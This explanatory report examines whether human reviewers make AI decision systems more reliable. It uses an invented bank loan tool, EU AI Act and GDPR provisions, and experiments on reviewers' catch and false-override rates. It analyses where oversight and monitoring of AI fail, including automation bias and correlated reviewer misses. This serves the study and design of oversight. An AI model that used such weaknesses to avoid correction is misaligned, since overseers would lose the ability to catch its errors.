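# Can Human Oversight Make AI Systems Reliable, and What Must Developers Disclose?

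## What reliability, human oversight and transparency mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to monitor an AI system in use and intervene when it goes wrong. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems in decisions with serious consequences for individuals. Many laws, with the European Union's AI Act of 2024 a leading example, allow this on condition that a person oversees the system. This condition rests on the assumption that the overseer will notice and correct the system's errors, so that the two together do better than the system alone.

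This report addresses how much reliability a human overseer can add to an AI system, and what developers, the companies that build AI systems and put them on the market, must disclose about how they built them. Disclosure matters more when oversight is weak. A bank could use a mediocre system if its staff caught and corrected nearly every error. But if overseers miss most errors, whatever reliability the arrangement has must come from the developer's data, design choices and testing. Outsiders cannot see any of that, so a bank that buys the system, a regulator that inspects it and a customer who is turned down can judge the developer's work only if the developer discloses it.

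In an invented example, a bank uses an AI tool to decide on applications for personal loans. A software company developed the tool and sold it to the bank, which receives 10,000 applications a day. For each application, the tool reads the form, the applicant's credit record and scanned documents such as payslips, then approves or refuses the loan. A bank employee, the reviewer, can look at any approval or refusal and overturn it. The tool's output is correct when it matches the decision that the bank's lending rules require, given the applicant's true circumstances. Repayment would be a poor test because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Each percentage point of error means 100 wrong decisions a day.

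### Reliability and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of correct outputs on one set of test cases. Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct output across all the cases and conditions its developer intends it for. Suppose the loan tool decides 97% of cases correctly in a test set made up mostly of salaried employees. It may still do much worse on seasonal workers, or on payslips in a format it has rarely processed. The 97% figure also doesn't show which applicants the errors affect. A tool that errs on a random 3% of applicants can have the same accuracy as one that errs on nearly every seasonal worker, but the two need different remedies.

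Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the gap between accuracy and reliability in current AI models. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a photograph, and arranged them in 136 families of four. The questions in a family share their logic but differ in surface details such as names or layout. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. Their strict measure is the probability that a model gets four tries right on each of the four questions in a family, sixteen tries in all. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

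Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five runs out of six. Its single-try accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs, and only five of them leave out the failed run, so the chance that all four are correct is 5/15, or 33%. The chance that at least one of the four is correct is 100%. The same six runs can therefore produce a score of 33%, 83% or 100%, and a buyer learns little from the score unless the developer says which measure it uses.

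Small differences in accuracy also grow when consistency counts. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict measure. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's tries had an independent 97.8% chance of success, it would succeed sixteen times in a row only about 70% of the time. It managed 92.4% because its errors clustered on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model always failed and half to questions that it failed on some runs. The bank can catch intermittent errors by running the same application twice, but somebody has to check the output against the facts to catch an error that the tool makes every time.

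Success on one case also did not reliably predict success on a very similar one. Among the twelve best models, most of the four-question families with any failure had failures on only one question.

These results don't give an error rate for a loan tool, because the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had failed and tested single answers without outside tools such as search. They do show that a model can score in the high nineties on easy tasks and still be quite inconsistent. The human results are also relevant, with some caution. Individual people answered 90.8% of the questions at the root of each family correctly, so a human check is fallible too. But people and models tended to find different things hard. People did worst on logical deduction, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, since a reviewer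 who made exactly the same mistakes as the tool would catch none of them.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) distinguish three positions an overseer can hold. A person in the loop takes part in every decision, so no loan decision leaves the bank until the reviewer has confirmed it. A person on the loop watches while the tool's decisions take effect and steps in when something looks wrong. A person in command decides whether the bank uses the tool at all, for which loans and within what limits. This person might be a head of lending who never sees an application. A bank can have people in all three positions at once.

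A single reviewer who looked at all 10,000 outputs in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each, and so would be in the loop in name only. The bank must hire many more reviewers, review only a selection of cases, or accept that its reviewer is on the loop. A reviewer who only watches also faces what Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher whose definition appears in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), called the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and to be able to take over. If she is right, improving the loan tool would make its reviewer worse at overseeing it.

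The three labels also don't specify what the person can change. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) offer a more precise test, drawn from the theory of computation. They treat the system as a program that pauses at certain points to consult a person, and ask whether the person's answer can lead to a different output. In what they call trivial monitoring, it never can, and the person can only let the program run or halt it. In an endpoint action, the program consults the person once, at the end, and the answer becomes the output. In an involved interaction, the program and the person pass the work back and forth. In their example of a route planner, a driver who may only accept or reject one proposed route is monitoring, one who picks from several routes is performing an endpoint action, and one who helps shape the journey from the start is in an involved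 interaction.

By this test, the loan reviewer has more power than the driver with one route. A driver who rejects the route is left without one, but the loan tool has only two possible outputs, so a reviewer who overturns a refusal grants the loan. The reviewer therefore decides every case he or she examines. An employee who could only switch the tool off would be a monitor. Chiodo and colleagues argue that monitors are especially prone to fatigue, to relying too much on the machine and to lacking the courage to stop it. They also argue that a human in the loop can fail in all three arrangements, because the person may lack time, training or authority, and because a badly built system may not act on the person's answers. Their argument is conceptual, so experiments are needed to show how often these failures happen.

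### Four kinds of transparency

"Transparency" covers at least four different things, and a company can provide one of them while withholding the rest.

| What people learn | In the loan example | Who can use it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| That AI is in use | A notice on the form that an AI tool decides applications | The applicant, who can ask for a person or go to another bank |
| Why one decision came out as it did | "Refused: income too low for this loan" | The applicant, who can correct a mistake or contest the refusal |
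| What the system does, and how well | The tool's purpose, its error rates, the groups of customers on whom it performs worse | The bank, which must decide whether and how to use the tool |
| How the developer built it | Where the training data came from, why the developer chose this design, which tests it ran and what they found | A regulator or independent expert, who must judge whether to believe the error rates |

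Official texts tend to group different kinds of transparency together. Recital 27 of the AI Act, which the commentary *Transparency Obligations* reproduces, defines transparency as including traceability, explainability, notice that AI is in use and information about a system's capabilities. Guidance from PANELFIT, a European research project on the law and ethics of information technology, groups a system's design choices and the reasons for deploying it with explanations of its output.

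The distinction matters because an explanation of one decision reveals very little about reliability. The loan tool could give a faithful reason for every refusal ("income too low") and still misread hundreds of payslips a day. An applicant who knows her own income might spot the error, but no single applicant can see the pattern, and those wrongly approved have no reason to complain. Reliability is a property of the tool over many cases, so the evidence for it has to come from a description of the system and its development, which only the developer can provide in full.

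### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. It permits high-risk systems only if they meet certain requirements. Limited-risk systems carry disclosure duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI, and minimal-risk systems carry no specific duties. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities. These models, such as large language models, can do many tasks and be built into many products.

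A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be, or be part of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or its use may appear on a list in the Act. The Commission gives credit scoring that denies someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use. The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, such as one that performs only a narrow procedural task. But under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version, a listed system that profiles people is still always high-risk. The loan tool profiles people by evaluating their finances, so it is high-risk with or without a reviewer.

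The Act divides its duties mainly between two roles. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", develops an AI system or has somebody develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority. In the example, the software company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. A bank that built the tool for itself would be both.

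The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them fit for effective human oversight and to supply information about them to deployers and regulators. It also loosely separates accuracy from reliability, since Article 15 requires both an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Under Article 9, developers must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. In this order, oversight supplements good design rather than replacing it.

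Most of this does not apply yet. The bans began to apply in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025 and the notice duties in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

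Sources differ on when the amendment was adopted. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, dates the adoption to 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, which is authoritative, dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The amending regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

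The official reason for the delay was that the national authorities and the technical standards, which set out how developers can comply, were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. The record on standards gives her some support. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

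The amendment also clarified a grace period that could matter more to the loan tool than the new date. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply. If one unit is sold before then, the grace period also covers later units of the same type and model. A software company that lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to other banks for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no fixed deadline for those sold to private banks.

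## What the law asks of human overseers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts how the bank can use the loan tool, because it limits decisions that a machine makes on its own. The AI Act's high-risk requirements, which will not apply to the tool before December 2027, will add requirements for the people who oversee it. The bank will then have to comply with both laws, and an arrangement that satisfies one can still breach the other.

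### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this right works as a prohibition, which binds an organisation whether or not anybody invokes it.

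An organisation may still fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

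SCHUFA is a German company that supplies credit scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but declined to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that the lenders made the decisions. She appealed after the regional data protection authority rejected her complaint, and a German court asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

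The Court answered that the score counts as a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases, so the score played "a determining role". The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the outcome depends on the German court's factual finding. A score that lenders often depart from might not count as a decision.

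The ruling makes the reviewer's signature a weak defence for the bank. Refusals that take effect without review are plainly automated. Those the reviewer signs are harder to classify, because the Court was considering a score that one company passed to another, not one passed to an employee of the same company. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, interpret the test as whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had full power to decide otherwise. On that reading, Article 22 still applies to the bank if its reviewer always follows the tool.

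A high rate of agreement doesn't show whether a reviewer checked the outputs, though. If the loan tool is right in 97% of cases, a perfect reviewer would confirm 9,700 of the day's 10,000 outputs, and one who never looked would confirm all 10,000. A regulator would have to find out how the reviewer reached those decisions.

Article 22 may change. According to EDRi (2026), a digital-rights campaign group, the European Commission has proposed moving away from the article's current form, a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise among member states no longer contained this change. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the EU institutions still had to negotiate with each other. The existing text applies until they finish.

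### Designing a system that people can oversee

Article 14 of the AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, especially risks that persist after the developer has met the Act's other requirements.

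Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software company might build a screen that shows each payslip beside the income figure the tool read from it. It might also instruct the bank to have an employee check every refusal of a seasonal worker.

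The developer must also supply the system in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results. The loan reviewer would need to know that the tool does worse on seasonal workers.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system says or fails to flag.
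- Interpret the output correctly. "Income too low" could mean that the applicant earns too little or that the tool misread her payslip.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely. If an update makes the tool misread every payslip, somebody must be able to halt it.

Article 14 describes what an overseer must be able to do but sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch, so much depends on how courts and regulators interpret "effectively".

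The law sets a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. A false match in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum can lead to someone being detained, but the rule does not apply in these areas if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

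### What the bank must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's duties as deployer. The bank must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though it remains free to organise its own staff. To the extent that it controls the tool's input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

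The bank must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately, keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them.

A bank or other financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law automatically fulfils the monitoring duty, and it can keep the logs with its other regulatory records. It must still appoint competent overseers. Article 26 doesn't say how much time a reviewer needs, but a bank that allows three seconds per case would struggle to argue that it had provided the "necessary support".

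### Who has to deal with automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It makes developers responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias. But the bias and many of its causes arise in the deployer's workplace. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, training, the complexity of the task, the social environment and whether anyone holds the overseer to account. A software company that develops a system can change the interface, the information on the screen and the manual, but only the bank that uses the system can reduce a reviewer's caseload.

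Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should have to address the causes they control, because the "competence, training and authority" in Article 26 make sense only in light of Article 14. This reading is plausible but not settled until a court adopts it. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that developers may treat their own duty as a notice requirement and just add a paragraph about bias to the manual. They argue that developers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely, because Article 14 requires effective oversight.

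Either duty would be hard to enforce. A reviewer who confirms one wrong refusal may have been biased, careless or misinformed, so an investigator needs a series of decisions to show bias. The investigator also needs to know which decisions were right. For loans, the bank's lending rules settle this, but other uses are less clear-cut. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose developer treats selection as fair if each minority group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. A tool that picks three of ten women and four of ten men fails this test, because 30% is 75% of 40%. The employer's overseer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts will have to depend on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in records such as the timestamps of a reviewer's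 decisions.

Naming only this bias could also lead a developer worried about liability to design the tool so that reviewers doubt it. Reviewers would then overturn correct decisions, which would harm the bank and its customers. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer the technical standards under the Act to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, which would also cover excessive distrust.

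### Why a person on the loop may protect more

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that a person who takes part in every decision can protect applicants less well than one who watches from outside. They define the two positions by cause and effect. A person in the loop has a constitutive role, which means that the process produces no decision without that person's contribution. When the process produces decisions by default and a person can prevent or change them, that person is on the loop and has a corrective role. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

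A reviewer who must confirm every refusal before it takes effect is a gate, even if they click "confirm" with little thought. People can exercise corrective control without intervening in individual cases. A manager can study the week's refusals and have the tool adjusted to correct later decisions, or restrict the tool in advance, for example by setting the largest loan it may approve.

As worded, Article 22 is satisfied if a person takes part in the decision, so someone who approves every case might meet that condition. Article 14 requires effective oversight. According to Baum and Laux, this means that someone is prepared for the task, can monitor the system, and can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A trained employee who examines 200 well-chosen cases a day and can suspend the tool may therefore protect applicants better than a colleague who confirms all 10,000.

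The argument compares good oversight on the loop with poor involvement in the loop, so it doesn't show that the corrective position is better in itself. Baum and Laux acknowledge that people who only watch must stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from doing the work. Article 14 also doesn't give applicants the right to be heard that Article 22 attaches to automated decisions based on contract or consent.

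A loan tool whose refusals take effect by default makes decisions by automated processing alone, so a bank that puts its reviewer on the loop needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly conclude from the SCHUFA ruling that an organisation can meet Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

If the bank gives one employee both roles, confirming decisions and watching for faults in the tool, that person may lack the distance to criticise the process, because they are part of it and have to keep applications moving. Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions, and that the system be designed to show where the employee's judgment differs from independent benchmarks.

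### Green's case against oversight requirements

A more radical criticism is that these laws rely on something people cannot do. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight in the public sector and sorted them by the principle each emphasises.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
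|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | Most high-stakes public decisions already involve a person, and a nominal sign-off can evade the rule |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | The developer of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, encourages staff to override it where appropriate | People are bad at judging when to override an algorithm |
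| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful" precisely, and its suggested components either do not help or are very hard to achieve |

The counts do not show how common each approach is worldwide. Ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern American risk-assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare, which Green included because they were controversial.

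The documents that call for meaningful input suggest that overseers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its advice. Green replies that judges and officials can usually disagree already and often make decisions worse when they do, that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists even after training. He is also sceptical of European and British guidance that treats a decision as automated if the person agrees with the machine too often. He argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides.

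Green's other objection is that oversight requirements legitimise faulty tools. The requirements reassure the public that a system is safe, and they shift blame from the people who chose it to the people who operate it. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers, though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible, because they decided to put such a system into use.

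Green finds a similar evasion in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But Green argues that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

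Green accepts that better design and training may improve oversight, but he leaves open how much. He doubts the improvement can be large, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. Even catching every error would not justify a use that is wrong in itself, such as mass surveillance.

Green therefore proposes "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgment and that rigorous, transparent tests support the algorithm, with stricter standards for higher stakes. If people will oversee the algorithm, the agency would need evidence that they can, first from experiments with laypeople and then from experiments with the professionals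 who will use it. It would also have to keep monitoring those professionals afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

A private bank could readily provide the written justification, but public approval would be harder to apply there. Fixed lending rules leave little need for discretion, so under Green's scheme a well-tested loan tool should decide most or all cases, with people in a limited supervisory role. If the tool is poorly tested, staff should make most of the decisions, and having someone review the tool's decisions would not make up for the missing tests.

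Green is somewhat more pessimistic about human reviewers than his evidence supports. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His demand for evidence is still sound, because an organisation whose reviewers catch errors should be able to show it. Article 14 does not explicitly require testing overseers and system together before use.

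### Which reasons for oversight survive

Legislators justify oversight as a way to catch mistakes, but they also appeal to human dignity and to the value of discretion, the freedom to respond to a person's circumstances where a rule would not. If the loan reviewer examines every case but notices only 5% of the tool's 300 daily errors, catching mistakes is a weak reason for having a reviewer, though the other reasons may hold up better.

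The review mostly fails to reduce residual risk, its purpose under Article 14, because the reviewer corrects 15 wrong decisions and leaves 285 in place. Those 15 could still be valuable as a sample. If 12 of them concern seasonal workers, the bank can stop using the tool for seasonal workers' applications and prevent errors the reviewer would never have noticed. The power to suspend a system can therefore be worth having even when case-by-case review achieves little, provided somebody studies the pattern in the corrections.

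The purpose of discretion is to depart from a rule that the tool may have applied correctly, so it doesn't depend on spotting errors in the same way. But the reviewer still has to think about the applicant independently. A reviewer who misses errors because of deference to the tool is unlikely to exercise much discretion either, and Green cites experiments in which algorithmic advice led people to give more weight to the factors it emphasised. The bank's fixed lending rules leave little room for discretion in any case.

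Dignity is the best reason to keep a person involved, but it supports the right in Article 22 to contest a decision, not routine sign-off, where nobody hears from the applicant. An applicant who contests a refusal can bring evidence that a reviewer working through a queue lacks, such as the correct figure from her payslip. An employee who is poor at finding errors unprompted may be quite good at recognising one when the applicant points it out. Being heard by someone who can change the outcome also has value for her, even if the refusal stands. But the right to contest puts the burden on people whom the tool has already harmed, as Green objects, and many of them will not know how to use it.

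## Calculating what a reviewer adds to reliability

A reviewer who corrects 15 of the loan tool's 300 daily errors may still not make it more reliable, because reviewers also overturn correct decisions. A good tool makes far more right decisions than wrong ones, so a small rate of mistaken overrides can cancel out a much higher rate of corrections.

### The break-even error rate

Let e be the tool's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, d, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the remaining errors are those the reviewer missed, e(1 − d), plus those the reviewer introduced, (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is therefore

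e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if this is smaller than e, which means that the reviewer must correct more decisions than he or she spoils: ed > (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives the break-even condition:

e > f / (d + f)

This formula assumes that the reviewer examines every case and that the tool has only two possible outputs, so overturning a wrong output always produces the right one. If the tool also set interest rates, a reviewer could replace one wrong rate with another. The formula also treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval as equally bad.

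Suppose the loan reviewer catches half of the tool's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions. For a day's 10,000 applications, the results are:

| | Tool wrong in 5% of cases | Tool wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 500 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 250 | 100 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer overturns | 190 | 196 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 440 | 296 |

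The break-even error rate is 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%. Below that rate, the bank would make fewer mistakes without the reviewer, even though the reviewer is no worse than before.

A bank can check whether its tool's error rate is below the threshold by carefully auditing a random sample of outputs. As a rule of thumb, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends roughly 3/q audits with no errors to show that the error rate is below q. For the loan tool, that is about 78 audits. A tool that errs in 2% of cases would pass all 78 only about one time in five, so the bank would usually need a larger sample.

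### Rates from a real experiment

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how often experts catch an AI system's mistakes. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI system's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the AI scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

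The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. If a reviewer disagreed at those rates and overturned every output they disagreed with, the break-even error rate would be 0.10/0.54, or about 18.5%. With a loan tool that is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases, this reviewer would increase the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 1,230.

Loan reviewers should have a lower false override rate, because a payslip leaves less room for opinion than a video's pacing does. But errors were also unusually common in the experiment, since the researchers altered 34 of the 120 scores. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

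Experts also often noticed an error without revising their rating. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI score contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Leaving a rating alone could be right, because the experts had chosen it before they saw the AI's score. But in a bank where the tool's decision stands unless someone overturns it, a doubt the reviewer doesn't voice counts as a miss.

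### Reviewers who miss the same errors

If two reviewers at a bank each catch half of the errors, together they catch three quarters only if their misses are independent, so that the second catches half of what the first missed. Suppose that 40% of the errors involve forgeries too good for any reviewer to spot, and that each reviewer independently catches five in six of the rest. Each reviewer alone still catches 50%, but together they catch only about 58%, so the second adds about 8 percentage points instead of 25.

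One video in the *EduPanel* study contained an error of this sort. Its narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched the video without AI help. If each expert had an independent 44% chance of noticing the error, all 12 would miss it about once in a thousand times. This is only one case, and it stands out because everyone missed the error, but it shows how experts with the same gap in their knowledge can fail together. Dong and colleagues' AI system did flag the error, so a different kind of checker may add more than another similar person.

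A second reviewer also makes mistaken overrides. If either reviewer can overturn a decision, and their mistakes are independent, the false override rate rises from 2% to almost 4%. In the 5% example, the bank would then make 501 wrong decisions, slightly more than with no review. In the example with undetectable forgeries, it would make about 585.

The bank could instead ask the second reviewer to look only at the 440 decisions that the first wants to overturn, and require both to agree. If they judge independently, this blocks nearly all of the 190 mistaken overrides and half of the 250 good ones. That leaves 379 wrong decisions, compared with 440 wrong decisions under one reviewer, for very little extra work. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer simply trusts the first or misreads the same documents.

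### Rare errors and harder errors

The calculation so far keeps the reviewer's rates fixed as the tool improves, but people behave differently when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists read had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. False alarms were less frequent when cancer was rare (20% against 27%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

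When targets are rare, people may be less willing to raise an alarm, or worse at telling targets from everything else. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in willingness but no reliable change in the ability to tell targets apart. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller than the average.

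A standard model of detection separates these two things. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, apply it to people who check automated work. Each output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions from correct outputs and from wrong outputs form two overlapping bell curves, and the reviewer objects to anything above a certain threshold. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, measures the reviewer's ability to discriminate:

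d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(2%) is −2.05. The loan reviewer's d′ (a different quantity from the catch rate d) is therefore 2.05. The *EduPanel* experts' d′, calculated in the same way, is about 1.13.

A reviewer who becomes less willing to object raises the threshold for objecting but gets no better or worse at telling errors from correct decisions. If the loan reviewer cut the false override rate from 2% to 0.5%, the catch rate would fall from 50% to 30%. With a tool that errs in 2% of cases, the reviewer would miss 140 errors and introduce 49. The total of 189 is lower than the 296 errors left when the reviewer objects more readily and the 200 the tool makes alone. Some reluctance to object is therefore sensible when the tool is good and both kinds of mistake are equally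 harmful. In cancer screening, it can do serious harm because a missed tumour usually matters much more than a false alarm.

Sometimes the remaining errors are harder to detect as well as rarer. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces, including pairs of different people that commercial face recognition systems had wrongly matched. The participants missed 8.5% of the false matches from a looser security setting and 21% of those from a stricter one. Their d′ fell from 1.81 to 1.24, probably because two faces must look more alike to be matched at a stricter setting.

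The participants also rejected a third of the true matches. At those rates, their review would reduce total errors only if more than about 27% of the system's matches were wrong at the looser setting, or 29% at the stricter one. These figures are probably too pessimistic for real use, because the researchers chose difficult true matches and showed each person three times as many mismatched pairs as matched ones. Edakoth and colleagues also found that the share of false matches people missed varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. A bank choosing between two equally accurate loan tools should therefore also ask which tool's errors its staff are better at spotting.

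### Time, cost and selective review

At three minutes per case, 10,000 applications take 500 hours to review, or a full eight-hour day for about 63 people. In the 5% example, the review would reduce the number of wrong decisions by 60, or one for about every 8.3 hours of work.

Suppose each review costs €2 and each wrong decision costs €200. Reviewing everything would cost €20,000 a day and save €12,000. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the general rule that review is worthwhile when the chance that an output is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance of an error after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. Here the threshold is 1 − 0.044 − 0.01, or 94.6%. The tool is right 95% of the time, so the rule does not support reviewing every output.

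The bank can do better by sending only doubtful cases to a person. Suppose the tool marks 1,000 applications as doubtful and these contain half of its 500 errors. A quarter of the marked decisions are wrong, far above the 3.8% break-even rate. The reviewer corrects 125 errors and introduces 15, which leaves 390 wrong decisions and takes a tenth of the work of reviewing every application. If the bank picked the 1,000 applications at random, it would still have 494 wrong decisions.

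*EviSearch* (2026) reports a similar gain for AI agents that extract data from clinical trials. Disagreements between the agents helped select 15.6% of the table cells for review, and these cells contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, compared with 93.0% for a random selection of the same size. The 93.0% figure implies a reviewer who corrects every error, so real gains would be smaller. The other 60% of the errors were in cells not selected for review.

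Selective review therefore depends on how well a system's confidence scores distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 medical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence percentage. In the proposed arrangement, answers above a confidence threshold are accepted and a clinician reviews the rest. Overall reliability is the accuracy of the accepted answers times their share of all cases, plus the accuracy of the reviewed answers times their share.

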